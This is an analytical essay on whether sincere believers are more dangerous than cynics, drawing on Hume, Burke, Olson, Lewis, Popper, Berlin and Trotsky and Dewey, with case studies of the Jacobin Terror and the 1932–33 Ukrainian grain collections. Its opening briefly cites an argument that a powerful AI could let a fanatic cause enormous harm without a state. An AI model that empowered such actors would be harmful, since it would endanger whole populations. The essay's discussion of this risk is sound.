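# Are True Believers More Dangerous Than Cynics? Historical Movements, the Arguments and the Case of AI Developers

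## What the claim says and how to test it

Political philosophers have long asked whether devotion to a cause makes people more dangerous than selfishness does. *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* (Katsafanas, 2019) recounts how Luther warned against raving field preachers with private revelations, and how Locke, Shaftesbury and Kant later tried to say what was wrong with the "fanatic" or "enthusiast". Eric Hoffer's *The True Believer* (1951) made the type familiar to a wide public. In 1963 the philosopher R. M. Hare, with fascism in mind, wrote that people become dangerous when they move from "the selfish pursuit of their own interests to the propagation of perverted ideals". Cassam's *Fanaticism* (2021) builds an account of the fanatic on that passage.

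The claim is that people sincerely devoted to a transformative mission pose more risk than people who serve such a mission for money, career or power. It usually concerns revolutionaries and religious militants. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, extends it to artificial intelligence, arguing that until now a fanatic needed a state to do enormous harm and that a sufficiently powerful AI might remove that condition.

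### Believers, cynics and fanatics

A true believer is someone who sincerely believes a cause is overridingly important and makes personal sacrifices for it. A cynic serves or uses a cause for money, position or power without believing in it, and a careerist is a cynic who wants promotion or job security. Katsafanas uses "true believer" more narrowly, for someone who clings to an ideal and refuses to expose it to rational criticism. The wider sense is needed here because a person can give up a good salary for a cause and still listen to objections.

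Moral conviction is a weaker notion. It means an attitude that a person experiences as a matter of right and wrong rather than taste or convention. Someone who opposes abortion out of moral conviction thinks it wrong everywhere, whereas driving on the left is wrong only where a rule forbids it. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) favours measuring moral conviction by asking people how far their feelings about an issue connect to their core moral beliefs, on a scale from "not at all" to "very much". It treats moral conviction as a matter of degree, distinct from how certain a person is or how important the issue seems to them.

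Ideological fanaticism is the extreme case. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines it by three traits together: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. Each trait comes in degrees and can occur without the others. The essay's hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi", for example, lacks the certainty and could therefore still be argued out of Nazism. The essay also warns against confusing fanaticism with strong moral conviction, and gives the example of Martin Luther King Jr., who stayed open to evidence, built coalitions across racial lines and opposed violence. King was a true believer by the definition above, and on most readings Hitler was too, so a claim about true believers has to cover both.

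### How to tell whether someone means it

Few people are purely true believers or purely cynics. Leader Maynard's *Ideology and armed conflict* (2019) distinguishes four ways an ideology can move someone to act. Commitment is attachment to the ideas for their own sake. Adoption is sincere acceptance of the ideas because they are tied to something else the person cares about, such as a grievance or a friend who has already joined. Conformity is going along with what others seem to expect, and instrumentalisation is calculated use of the ideas. Most participants in a conflict act on some mixture of these, and wholly committed believers appear to be rare among them.

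The mixture also changes over time. Fidel Castro tied his government to communism only some months after the revolution of January 1959, largely because of Cold War incentives, according to Leader Maynard. Cuban leaders later came to believe in the doctrine quite sincerely. Sometimes ambition produces belief. Leader Maynard cites the historian Michael Allen, who found that many Nazi perpetrators grew genuinely attached to the ideals of the organisations that promoted their careers. These people were both careerists and believers, so a researcher who classifies them as only one partly decides the result in advance.

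Historians can't observe sincerity directly, so they have to infer it from sources such as private papers. Leaders who keep up an ideology only for the public should drop it in private. The Soviet archives suggest that officials didn't. According to a 1999 study by Gould-Davies, quoted by Leader Maynard, they took ideology very seriously "in forums never intended for public scrutiny" for most of the Cold War. This is good evidence against the idea that Soviet ideology was all rhetoric, but weaker evidence about any single official, who had colleagues to impress even in private.

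The hardship a person accepts for a cause is another clue to whether they believe in it. In 1842 the American abolitionist Stephen Foster stood up uninvited at a meeting and began to lecture against slavery. People there threw him down a flight of stairs. He went on to lecture at other venues, where he met more violence. Careerism is a poor explanation for that. Hardship is the strongest evidence when someone accepts it early, because joining a movement that is poor and hunted takes more belief than joining one that can offer government posts.

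The clearest evidence comes from cases where people's beliefs conflict with their interests. Hare imagined asking a Nazi what should happen to him if he turned out to be Jewish. An opportunist would abandon the cause, whereas a fanatic would answer that he too deserved to die. Similar conflicts sometimes occur in history. Islamic State refused to cooperate with other groups and enforced its law with a brutality that damaged its own prospects. It also spent resources on holding Dabiq, a town of little strategic value, because a prophecy placed the final battle there.

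Self-defeating conduct can be evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can also be shrewd. Lenin, Mao and Osama bin Laden all thought a great deal about strategy, and Leader Maynard argues that this was part of their worldview rather than a departure from it. A researcher who accepts only self-defeating conduct as proof of sincerity will misclassify prudent believers as cynics. Only reckless believers will be left in the sample, which by itself would make belief look dangerous.

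Cruder shortcuts are worse. One is to treat inconsistent beliefs as a sign of insincerity, though people often hold such beliefs sincerely. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* guesses that perhaps 5 to 25 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's roughly 100 million members are true believers. It cites, as a sign that most are careerists, a Pew analysis in which 40 per cent of members believed in feng shui, which is hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism.

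### Three questions inside one claim

Even if we knew who truly believed, "more dangerous" could mean doing harm more often, doing greater harm at worst, or being harder to stop. In an invented example, one of 100 believers kills 1,000 people and the other 99 kill nobody, while each of 100 cynics kills 12. The cynics do harm more often, but a believer does the greatest harm.

| | 100 believers | 100 cynics |
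|---|---|---|
| Share who kill anyone | 1% | 100% |
| Total killed | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Average per person | 10 | 12 |
| Worst single person | 1,000 | 12 |

The cynics do harm more often and are worse on average, so an employer filling an ordinary post would worry about them. But the believers are worse at the extreme, which gives anyone deciding who should control a nuclear arsenal reason to look closely at them.

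The averages are also fragile. If the one murderous believer had killed 1,300 people, the believers' average would be 13, and that one person would have reversed the ranking. A researcher who studied ten randomly chosen believers would have a 90% chance of finding no killer among them, and might well report that believers are harmless.

Real mass killings roughly follow this pattern. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, for a total of 266 million deaths. The ten worst account for 181 million of those deaths, or 68 per cent. A few cases therefore dominate any average. Their death tolls are uncertain, and how they are counted depends on debatable choices, such as whether to treat the Second World War as one event or three.

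Psychologists have found some reason to think that believers are harder to stop than cynics, which death tolls cannot show. A cynic will usually give way if offered enough in return. Delton and colleagues (2020), whose work Skitka and colleagues review, adapted economic games to represent compromises on political issues. Players who held their position with moral conviction bargained more aggressively and conceded less to someone they thought disagreed with them. People with strong moral convictions also resist majority opinion, even in public.

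But the same stubbornness should make a believer harder to recruit into a crime that the crowd or the government favours, at least when the crime conflicts with the belief. A system can also be very hard to stop when hardly anyone in it believes. Leader Maynard notes that very few people seem to have believed the official ideology in the last decade of the Soviet Union, yet people kept complying with it for years, largely because each expected everyone else to.

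### Why a list of atrocities cannot settle it

Counting the believers behind history's worst atrocities would be a poor test of the claim. There would be many, but there might be many even if belief had no effect on cruelty, because believers are over-represented among people who attempt anything large. Skitka and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 21 data sets, with 40 issues and 39,085 cases, in which stronger moral conviction went with more activism and more voting, equally on the left and the right. During a refugee crisis in Hungary, it also predicted who would help refugees by working in shelters and collecting donations. Voting is a long way from revolution, but in these studies people with weaker convictions were less likely to act.

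Suppose there had been 1,000 attempts to remake a society, 800 led by believers and 200 by cynics, and that 5 per cent of each kind ended in massacre. Believers would be responsible for 40 massacres and cynics for 10. A list of massacres would therefore show believers behind four in every five, even though the risk per attempt was the same. The list would leave out the 760 attempts that believers led without a massacre, including those led by reformers.

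Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, gives a real example of this mistake from the study of economic development. Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico had all grown fast while their governments kept organised labour weak, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and plotted the scores against their growth between 1960 and 1982. Among the East Asian countries, repression appeared to account for more than half of the variation in growth (r² = 0.56). In the larger sample, which included slow-growing countries, r² fell to 0.07 and the slope turned slightly negative. The slow-growing countries had repressed labour just as often. Geddes claimed only to have shown that the apparent link disappears when these countries are included, since a two-variable test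 cannot refute the hypothesis.

Research on mass killing has had a similar gap. *Retreating from the Brink* (2012) argues that studies of genocide need to include negative cases, places where genocide was about as likely but did not happen.

One can push this correction too far. If conviction leads people to try to remake society, it adds to the number of massacres even if the rate per attempt stays the same. We should count harm per person when asking whether the world would be safer with fewer zealots, but harm per attempt when asking who should run a project that will go ahead anyway.

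The claim is also hard to test because whether someone is called a fanatic can depend on whether people approve of the cause. In 1836 the pro-slavery senator John C. Calhoun accused the abolitionists of waging a war of fanaticism. William Wilberforce, the British campaigner against the slave trade, had answered the same charge in 1816 by saying that if feeling for the suffering of others made a man a fanatic, he was "one of the most incurable fanatics ever permitted to be at large". Few people would call Wilberforce a fanatic today, and the reason seems to be mostly that his cause was good. When the label depends on a moral judgment in this way, the claim that fanatics do terrible things can never turn out false, because the cruelty is taken as proof of the fanaticism that is then used to explain it.

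Cassam's definition partly shares this problem. A fanatic in Cassam's full sense has unwarranted contempt for other people's interests and pursues "perverted" ideals, meaning morally objectionable ones. William Lloyd Garrison, who led the radical American abolitionists, could not qualify whatever his temperament. Cassam does have independent evidence about Garrison, who admitted to uncertainty, invited arguments that might change his mind and was a pacifist. But if fanatics must have bad ideals, it is nearly true by definition that they are harmful. Hare himself later took a different view, holding in 1981 that a person can be fanatical even about sound moral opinions. The three-part definition of ideological fanaticism has a milder form of the problem, because one part is readiness for violence. Evidence that ideological fanatics are violent therefore shows little about true believers in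 general.

An exchange in the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* illustrates the slide. One reader objected that the Mongols had conquered and slaughtered without much ideology. The reply quoted a footnote, according to which Genghis Khan may have believed that the supreme deity Tengri had ordained a great destiny for him. The essay also attributes King Leopold's killings in the Congo primarily to greed, but adds that colonial racism, as a form of fanaticism, played a part. Both explanations may be right, but almost anyone who kills on a large scale has some belief that makes the killing seem right, so a reader determined to find one will succeed.

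Testing the claim fairly means first identifying believers from evidence that predates the harm, such as early writings, private letters and sacrifices made before there was anything to gain, and then recording what all of them went on to do. This is hard to do for historical movements, because the surviving papers belong disproportionately to people who became famous.

### The competing answers

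There are three competing views on what such a count would show. The first is that conviction is the greater danger, because it removes limits that self-interested people would respect. The second is that self-interest is more dangerous, because careerists and profit-seekers will serve whatever cause pays them. The third is that how strongly people believe matters less than what they believe, above all whom their doctrine permits them to hurt.

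## The argument that conviction is more dangerous than self-interest

The idea that principled people are more dangerous than greedy ones goes back at least to the eighteenth century. In *Of Parties in General* (1741), David Hume distinguished political parties based on interest, such as nobles and commoners each defending their own powers, from those based on principle or on affection for a ruling family. He called parties of interest "the most reasonable, and the most excusable", because people are selfish and a legislator should expect them to be. Parties of principle puzzled him, at least when the principle made no practical difference. He observed that two travellers going opposite ways can pass each other on a wide road, but two people with opposite religious doctrines come to blows, although each could worship in peace. He concluded that modern religious parties were "more furious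 and enraged than the most cruel factions" that interest and ambition had ever produced.

Hume blamed priests as well as believers for this fury. Ordinary Christians fought over principle, he wrote, but the priests who stirred them up wanted authority and were really a party of interest. His worst case therefore combines self-interested leaders with sincere followers. He also thought conflicts of interest did more damage under a despot, where the stronger group oppresses the weaker with impunity.

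Edmund Burke drew the contrast more sharply in *A Letter to a Noble Lord* (1796). The Duke of Bedford had attacked Burke's pension from the Crown, and Burke replied by telling the duke what French revolutionaries would do to his estates. He called them fanatics who would have been easier to manage if they had acted from self-interest alone. He said they would wait two thousand years for the good they promised, and never saw any way to achieve it except through some evil. Burke was their enemy, so the letter is poor evidence about the Jacobins. Even he said they wanted the duke's land as loot as well as material for an experiment.

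This reflected a broader hope that self-interest could restrain worse motives. The economist Albert Hirschman traced the history of that hope in *The Passions and the Interests* (1977). Writers of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries feared princes' passion for glory and conquest, and some came to think that the love of gain, a steadier and more predictable motive, might restrain it. Hirschman did not claim that events had proved this argument right. He also recorded Tocqueville's worry that people absorbed in making money would leave politics to anyone who wanted to seize it.

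### The bandit who settles down

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson showed how greed alone could make a ruler spare his subjects. He started from a puzzle about China in the 1920s. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily, yet most people there apparently much preferred him to White Wolf, a roving bandit he fought off. A roving bandit takes everything, since whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit, who stays and monopolises the stealing, gets more over time by taking only part of what people produce, so that they have a reason to keep producing. He also has a reason to stop anyone else from robbing or killing them.

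Even a ruler who cares about no one else will pay for roads and courts. Suppose he collects a third of any rise in national income. He gains by spending another dollar on public goods as long as it raises income by more than three dollars, because his third is then more than the dollar he spent.

A self-interested ruler has reason to leave his subjects' property alone only if he expects a long reign. If a farm is worth $100 and yields $10 a year in tax, then, ignoring interest, a ruler who expects to last 20 years will collect $200 by leaving it alone. One who expects to last five will collect only $50, so he does better by seizing it. Olson wrote that a ruler with no reason to think about the future becomes a roving bandit again, and that there are almost countless historical examples of rulers confiscating property and debasing coinage for short-term gain. Even a secure autocrat can't make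 a fully believable promise to respect property, since no court can hold him to it.

The bandit also spares only people who are worth more to him alive and free. Olson noted that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because captives produced too little to justify guarding them. By the same reasoning, a purely greedy ruler would enslave people once doing so became profitable, and would drive them off their land if it was worth more to him than their taxes.

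Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) doubts that settled rulers behave like profit-maximisers, and cites Stalin and Mao. Their examples can be used to argue that conviction is the greater danger. Both men ruled enormous numbers of taxpayers for decades, and both governments killed taxpayers on a huge scale, so revenue can't have been all they cared about. But their other motives needn't have been ideological. They could have feared rivals, and Olson himself thought that most of the harm autocrats did came from their appetite for military power, prestige and territory. A ruler who craves prestige is neither a true believer nor the revenue-seeking bandit of Olson's model. Olson's argument supports only the narrower claim that a secure ruler who mainly wants revenue has reason to keep his subjects alive and working.

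### A clear conscience and a goal without an end

In *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment*, the novelist and Christian writer C. S. Lewis attacked the view that the state should cure criminals or deter others, but never punish people because they deserve it. He objected that a thief under compulsory treatment, unlike one with a fixed sentence, is held until experts call him cured, which may be never. More generally, Lewis argued that a robber baron's cruelty may sometimes subside and his greed may at some point be satisfied, but people who torment us for our own good will do it without end, because they act "with the approval of their own conscience".

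That passage describes two mechanisms. One is that conscience, which ordinarily resists cruelty, can come to approve of it. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn made the same point in *The Gulag Archipelago* (1973), his history of the Soviet prison camps. He wrote that Shakespeare's villains stopped at about a dozen corpses because they had no ideology. Macbeth's excuses were feeble and his conscience tormented him, whereas an ideology lets a killer regard his crimes as good deeds and expect praise for them. But Macbeth also lacked railways, camps and a secret police, so ideology may not explain the whole difference in scale. And the interrogators Solzhenitsyn described in the same chapter knew that the cases were fabricated but kept working for power and gain, so they evidently did not need their consciences to approve.

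Conscience can also stop cruelty, as an example in Lewis's essay shows. When punishments in eighteenth-century England grew too harsh for the public's moral sense, juries refused to convict, and reform eventually followed. Those jurors acted on moral conviction as much as Lewis's busybodies did.

The other mechanism is that an ideal's followers may never be satisfied. Lewis's comparison depends on greed being satisfiable, but Olson pointed out that an autocrat's consumption is not limited to what he can personally eat, wear or live in. Many causes also have achievable goals. A campaign for the vote, for example, ends when everyone can vote. The danger Lewis described comes from open-ended aims, such as a purified nation or a perfected human being, and limitless ambition for money or territory carries the same danger.

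Lewis thought that the idea of desert would supply the missing limit, since a deserved punishment has a definite size, but for some people it apparently doesn't. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people that asked whether, if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. Between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed, chose "forever" when also asked how long evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey the figure was 19 to 25 per cent. The six countries shared the sample, so each percentage rests on fewer than 200 people on average, and agreeing with a survey question is far from acting on it.

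### Bribes, bad news and recruits

The three traits of ideological fanaticism that the same essay identifies help explain why a fanatic might be hard to stop. Hatred of an evil "them" supplies the motive for mass harm, readiness for violence turns the hatred into action, and certainty keeps the believer from reconsidering. Hitler saw the advantage of conviction, and wrote in 1925 that violence without a spiritual base would be "wavering and uncertain".

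People who see politics as a war between good and evil are hard to buy off, because they regard compromise as betrayal. A town can pay a warlord to leave it alone, but it has less to offer an army that believes the townspeople serve Satan. Some experiments on sacred values suggest that offering money may make matters worse. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* adds that fanatics tend to be overconfident about winning and may even welcome a war that other people would make concessions to avoid.

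But a cynic can't always be bribed either. A bribe works only when the person offering it controls something the cynic can't simply take, so appealing to a cynic's greed helps people with bargaining power much more than it helps a defenceless village.

Certainty affects how believers explain failure. The Nazi leader Rudolf Hess declared that the Führer was always right, and the Khmer Rouge had a slogan that Angkar, the movement's ruling organisation, could not make mistakes. People who believe the plan can't be wrong will blame a failed harvest on somebody. The authorities then look for saboteurs, and with enough force they can make innocent people confess. During the Great Purge, Stalin's secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people until they confessed to imaginary treason. Each confession then seemed to prove that sabotage, not the plan, had caused the failures.

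Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that even a benevolent ruler can do harm through "utopian engineering", the attempt to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint. Such a large change is bound to hurt many people, and a ruler who means to finish it has to ignore or silence their complaints, including the ones that would have revealed a mistake. Because everything changes at once, nobody can tell which change did the damage. Popper preferred piecemeal reform, which tackles one evil at a time so that people can see an error and reverse it.

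Popper's problem can also arise under a cynic, because frightened officials will hide a failed harvest from a boss who cares only about keeping his job. Belief adds a further problem, since a ruler who believes can read an honest report and decide that its author is a traitor. Dismissing evidence in this way also puts fanatics at a disadvantage when they compete for power. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists poor judgement of evidence and difficulty in building broad coalitions among their disadvantages. Certainty may therefore make a fanatical government more destructive, but also make fanatics less likely to form one.

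Finally, demands for sacrifice may attract followers. In *The True Believer*, Hoffer argued that a rising mass movement appeals to people who want to escape an unwanted self, whereas an ordinary organisation appeals to people who want to get ahead. Demands for sacrifice therefore draw in the first group. Hoffer thought that a movement that had begun to attract career-seekers was past its most vigorous stage. Members of a movement that demands sacrifice can also compete to prove their loyalty by adopting ever more extreme views and punishing the slightest dissent.

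Hoffer offered aphorisms and historical examples but did not systematically count who joined which movements. His account is plausible, but it would apply equally to a good cause, since nonviolent campaigners who accept beatings also win admirers.

This mechanism also leaves open what the leader believes. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, the leaders of fanatical movements were often malignant narcissists, while their followers were frequently ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. Hume's priests and their congregations fit the same pattern. A narcissistic leader may fully believe the doctrine, but devoted followers are just as useful to one who doesn't, so the mechanism is better evidence that believers are dangerous as followers than as leaders.

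### The arithmetic of a vast end

Isaiah Berlin thought that the size of the promised good could by itself lead people to do great harm. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988) he asked what sacrifice could be too great if it made humanity just and happy forever. Someone who truly believes that such a result is possible will accept any sacrifice to achieve it. Berlin argued that the perfect society is incoherent, because real human values such as liberty and equality conflict and no arrangement can satisfy all of them fully. People would therefore be sacrificed for a society that could never exist.

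Suppose an action would raise the chance of saving 10 billion lives by 0.1 percentage points. In expectation, it counts as saving 10 million lives (0.1% of 10 billion). Even if it would certainly kill one million people, the expected net gain is nine million lives. By this reasoning, any harm short of 10 million deaths seems permitted.

The sum leaves out the chance that the action will backfire. A purge meant to protect a revolution might discredit it or hand power to someone worse. The table keeps the million certain deaths and varies only the added chance that the action dooms the 10 billion.

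| Added chance of saving 10 billion | Added chance of dooming 10 billion | Certain deaths | Expected balance of lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 1 million | +9 million |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 1 million | +4 million |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 1 million | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 million | −1 million |

When the two chances are equal, they cancel, leaving only the million certain deaths. The action can be expected to save more lives than it takes only if (*p* − *q*) × *N* is greater than *H*, where *p* is the added chance of success, *q* the added chance of disaster, *N* the number of lives at stake and *H* the number of certain deaths. Here *p* must exceed *q* by more than 0.01 percentage points. It would take more than a million comparable attempts to tell a 0.1 per cent chance from a 0.09 per cent chance by experience, and there are only a few dozen revolutions to learn from.

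A larger goal makes this worse. With 10 trillion future people at stake instead of 10 billion, an advantage of just over one in ten million would justify the same million deaths. No historical evidence could confirm or refute an advantage that small, so the decision rests on the believer's confidence. Philosophers sometimes use "fanaticism" for this willingness to stake a great deal on a tiny chance of an enormous good. This differs from the three-part kind of fanaticism, because a person can make this calculation without hating anyone.

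A fair reply is that *p* and *q* need not be equal, and that anyone who evacuates a city before a possible flood also imposes definite hardship for an uncertain benefit. People with good evidence about the odds may be right to act on it. But flood forecasters have a record that others can check. When both probabilities are guesses, any judgment about which is larger is also a guess, while the deaths are certain.

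A cynic can use the same calculation, since an official who wants a promotion can put it in a memo without believing it. Sincere believers are probably worse at estimating *q*, because people join a cause expecting it to do good, which makes it harder for them to imagine how it might do harm.

### Trotsky and Dewey on ends and means

Leon Trotsky and the American philosopher John Dewey argued over this in the late 1930s. Stalin's courts had charged Trotsky, by then in exile in Mexico, with treason. Dewey headed an international commission that held hearings there in April 1937 and cleared him, as the American Marxist George Novack (1965) recounts. A member of the commission, the former German communist deputy Wendelin Thomas, suggested to Trotsky that Stalin's crimes grew out of the Bolsheviks' belief that the end justifies the means.

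Trotsky (1937), in *The Questions of Wendelin Thomas*, wrote that no means are good or bad in themselves, and that means are good if they increase human power over nature and abolish the power of some people over others. But he denied that this justified falsehood and treachery, which he wrote can "in no wise be appropriate means" if the aim is the liberation of mankind.

Trotsky was more permissive a year later in *Their Morals and Ours* (1938), where he wrote that war without lies was as unimaginable as a machine without oil. His best argument, which few people except pacifists can easily answer, was about the Spanish Civil War. Many of his critics supported the Republic against Franco. He argued that because modern war kills old people and children, anyone who wanted the Republic to fight already accepted that an end can justify terrible means. He added that the Republican government in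 Barcelona had deceived journalists and its own population to protect a session of parliament from bombing, and asked whether it could have acted in any other way.

He then applied the principle to his own conduct. In 1919, during the Russian Civil War, he had issued a decree that made hostages of army commanders' relatives to guard against treachery. Trotsky took full responsibility for the decree and said it had led to scarcely a single execution. He also claimed that "hundreds of thousands of lives" would have been saved if the revolution had been less generous from the beginning. This again uses a vast end to justify severe means. Trotsky counted the lives that more severity might have saved but ignored the chance that it would produce more enemies or a more brutal state.

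Trotsky did set real limits. In a passage that Workers Vanguard later reprinted, he ruled out means that set workers against one another, try to make the masses happy without their participation, or replace the masses' faith in themselves with worship of leaders. But the revolutionaries would decide for themselves whether they had broken these limits.

Dewey's reply, *Means and Ends* (1938), granted more than Trotsky's other critics did, agreeing that there are no eternal moral truths and that only consequences can justify an action. But Dewey objected that Trotsky used "end" to mean both the result an action actually produces and the result the person has in mind. Only the first can justify anything, and a sincere belief that a method will liberate mankind is not evidence that it will.

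Dewey argued that Trotsky's own principle required him to examine every promising method and ask what it was likely to bring about. Trotsky had instead deduced his method, class struggle, from a supposed law of history. Dewey compared this to a doctor deducing the only possible cure from a favourite law of biology and seeing no need to examine anything further. Even a true law of history would not show that the outcome would be liberation, or which of the many ways of waging class struggle to use. Dewey thought that deducing methods in this way encouraged "a fanatical and even mystical devotion" to certain ways of conducting the struggle.

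Dewey's objection is the most useful correction to the argument from Hume onwards, because the fault he identifies is exempting a method from evidence, which a sincere person need not do. But his test has weaknesses. A commander in a civil war can't wait to see how a policy turns out. An honest inquiry might also conclude that taking hostages works, and Dewey's principle would then provide no separate reason to refuse. People using the test must also estimate *p* and *q*, and even careful people can get them badly wrong.

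Trotsky meant to write a rejoinder, but other work prevented it. He and Dewey also left open the question of why the Soviet revolution took the course it did. Dewey suggested, without pursuing the point, that its course might be easier to understand once one saw that its leaders had deduced their methods from a law. Trotsky blamed Stalin's bureaucracy, which he wrote in *Their Morals and Ours* had remade the ruling party by "executing revolutionists and recruiting careerists".

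## How three revolutionary movements set ordinary morality aside

Trotsky and Dewey argued mostly from principle about whether a great end had led revolutionaries to terrible means. Enough speeches, memoirs and party documents survive from the French Revolution, the Soviet famine and Khmer Rouge Cambodia to trace that process step by step. Because all three cases ended in mass death, we can't use them to estimate how often believers kill, but they can help us see what belief contributed and how much war or ambition would explain without it.

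### The Jacobin Terror, 1793–94

Maximilien Robespierre, a provincial lawyer, began as an opponent of the death penalty. He spoke against it in the Constituent Assembly on 30 May 1791, during the penal code debate recorded in *Discussion du projet de Code pénal*. In that speech, *On the Death Penalty*, he allowed killing only outside civil society, where a man alone with a determined attacker must kill or die. He argued that an accused person in the hands of the state is weaker than a child facing an adult, and that we call a victor who kills his captives a barbarian. He added that judges make mistakes and nobody can compensate the dead, but the Assembly kept the penalty.

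Eighteen months later, Robespierre asked for an exception. The monarchy had fallen, and the new assembly, the Convention, was deciding what to do with Louis XVI. On 3 December 1792, in *Asking the Death Penalty for Louis XVI*, he told the deputies, "Louis is not the accused. You are not the judges!" He said they were statesmen and had to adopt a measure of public welfare. He argued that a people who overthrow a tyrant return to a state of nature in their dealings with him. This extended the exception he had allowed in 1791, for a man fighting off an attacker, to a prisoner under guard. The first rule he gave up was the one against killing captives, and he wanted Louis executed without a trial. The Convention tried Louis anyway and guillotined him on 21 January 1793.

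The exception soon covered many more people. By the spring of 1793 France was at war with most of its neighbours, and the Vendée, in the west, had revolted. The Convention created a Revolutionary Tribunal in March, and in September its Law of Suspects allowed the authorities to arrest people whose words or connections marked them as friends of tyranny. By then Robespierre had joined the Committee of Public Safety, which in effect governed the country.

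Robespierre set out the theory on 5 February 1794, in *On the Principles of Political Morality*. He said the revolution aimed at "the tranquil enjoyment of liberty and equality". He believed that virtue, by which he meant love of country and of equality, came naturally to the people. But during a revolution, he argued, a popular government needed both virtue and terror, which he defined as "justice prompt, severe and inflexible". He said that the state owed protection only to peaceable citizens, that royalists and conspirators were not citizens, and that pardoning the oppressors of humanity was cruelty. In 1791 he had said that a legislator who relies on harsh penalties wears out the springs of government by winding them too tight, but he now urged the deputies to keep using such penalties.

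Robespierre said he was not justifying any excess, and he threatened death to anyone who turned the terror against peaceable people. But the government decided who was peaceable, just as Trotsky's revolutionaries would judge their own conduct. In December 1793 the journalist Camille Desmoulins, a school friend of Robespierre's, called for a committee of clemency. The Tribunal sent him to the guillotine on 5 April 1794 with Georges Danton, who had also wanted to relax the Terror.

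Executions did not produce the united republic that Robespierre had described, and he responded by making them easier. A law of 10 June 1794 took away the accused's right to counsel and left the Tribunal only two verdicts, acquittal or death. The Tribunal sent nearly 1,400 people to the guillotine in the next seven weeks, more than in the previous fourteen months. Robespierre's colleagues then turned on him and had him guillotined on 28 July.

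In the 1930s, the historian Donald Greer counted about 17,000 death sentences in the records of the Terror across France. He estimated the total deaths at 35,000 to 40,000, including people who died in prison and people soldiers shot without trial. The civil war in the Vendée killed far more, with estimates for both sides together ranging from over 100,000 to more than 200,000. Historians disagree about how many of those deaths to count as part of the Terror.

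Greer's figures also support the main objection to blaming belief, that the Jacobins were fighting for survival. About seven in ten of the death sentences came from the west and south-east, where there was armed revolt. A government with no ideology might well have shot rebels too. War explains the timing less well. By the time of Robespierre's speech, the government had largely put down the revolts and the threat of invasion had receded, as an introduction to *On Political Morality*, another edition of the speech, points out. Robespierre argued that the republic still faced secret enemies inside it, and no military victory could end a danger that came from hidden corruption.

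Even the June law has other explanations. A few weeks earlier, two people had apparently tried to kill leading Jacobins, including Robespierre, and the government had been moving political trials from the provinces to Paris, which raised the number of executions there. World History Encyclopedia's *Robespierre & the Death Penalty* cautions that nobody can know Robespierre's motives. Still, fear of invasion is a poor reason for killing Desmoulins, who was not allied with the Austrians. Belief seems to explain rather little of the total death toll, but more of the refusal to stop the killing.

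### Grain collection in Ukraine, 1932–33

Lev Kopelev was 20 when he went into the Ukrainian countryside to help the Communist Party collect grain. He later became a dissident, and in his *Education of a True Believer* (1980) he tried to work out how he could have taken part. He describes his generation as "fanatical adepts of a new creed" with Stalin as its high priest. Production figures enthralled them, and he was elated when the Stalingrad factory began making 120 tractors a day.

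The party believed that large collective farms would feed the cities, pay for industry and free peasants from ignorance. At first, grain collections seemed to support this belief. The state collected 464 million poods in Ukraine in 1930 (about 7.6 million tonnes), up from 300 million the year before. Then collections fell to 434 million in 1931. Some people blamed drought and others bad management, but Kopelev remembers that almost everyone talked of sabotage.

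In May 1932 the government tried concessions, cutting the Ukrainian grain target to 356 million poods and promising that peasants who met it could sell their surplus freely from January. In July it forbade officials to impose arbitrary quotas. But on 7 August a law that Stalin himself drafted made anyone who took collective property an enemy of the people, and the penalty could be death. Two weeks later another decree set a penalty of five to ten years in a camp for peasants who sold grain early. By the beginning of October, Ukraine had delivered only 25.9 per cent of the plan. In December the government blacklisted villages that fell short, stopped all trade with them and emptied their shops.

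Kopelev and his companions searched for whatever food was left. In another memoir, excerpted in *When Mortals Say 'Ends Justify Means', Do Devils Smile* (2020), he recalls probing the earth with an iron rod and emptying old people's storage chests while he tried not to hear the children crying. The first ordinary rule he broke was the one against taking food from people who have none to spare. He told himself that the peasants would be better off in the end, that their suffering came from their own ignorance or from class enemies, and that he knew better than they did what they should sow. *Ukraine and the Words That Lead to Mass Murder* (Applebaum, 2022) quotes his recollection of telling himself that he must not give in to "debilitating pity".

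Kopelev saw children with swollen bellies and corpses in peasant huts, and he had doubts. He quietened them with phrases such as "we went too far" and "objective historical need". He wrote that he and his friends feared losing their faith most of all. Viktor Kravchenko, another member of a collection brigade, described half-closing his eyes and his mind. Kopelev had to work at believing, unlike the untroubled fanatics people usually imagine.

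When the harvest campaign failed, the leadership blamed sabotage and lax local officials. Stalin gave the Central Committee a sensible economic explanation in January 1933, when he said that the promise of free trade had naturally made peasants hesitate to deliver grain at the lower state price. But he also warned that enemies had got into the collective farms and that local Communists had failed to notice, and he ordered special punishment for Communists who showed mercy to "saboteurs". Between February and November the party removed 237 district secretaries in Ukraine, and a purge that examined 120,000 members and candidates expelled 27,000.

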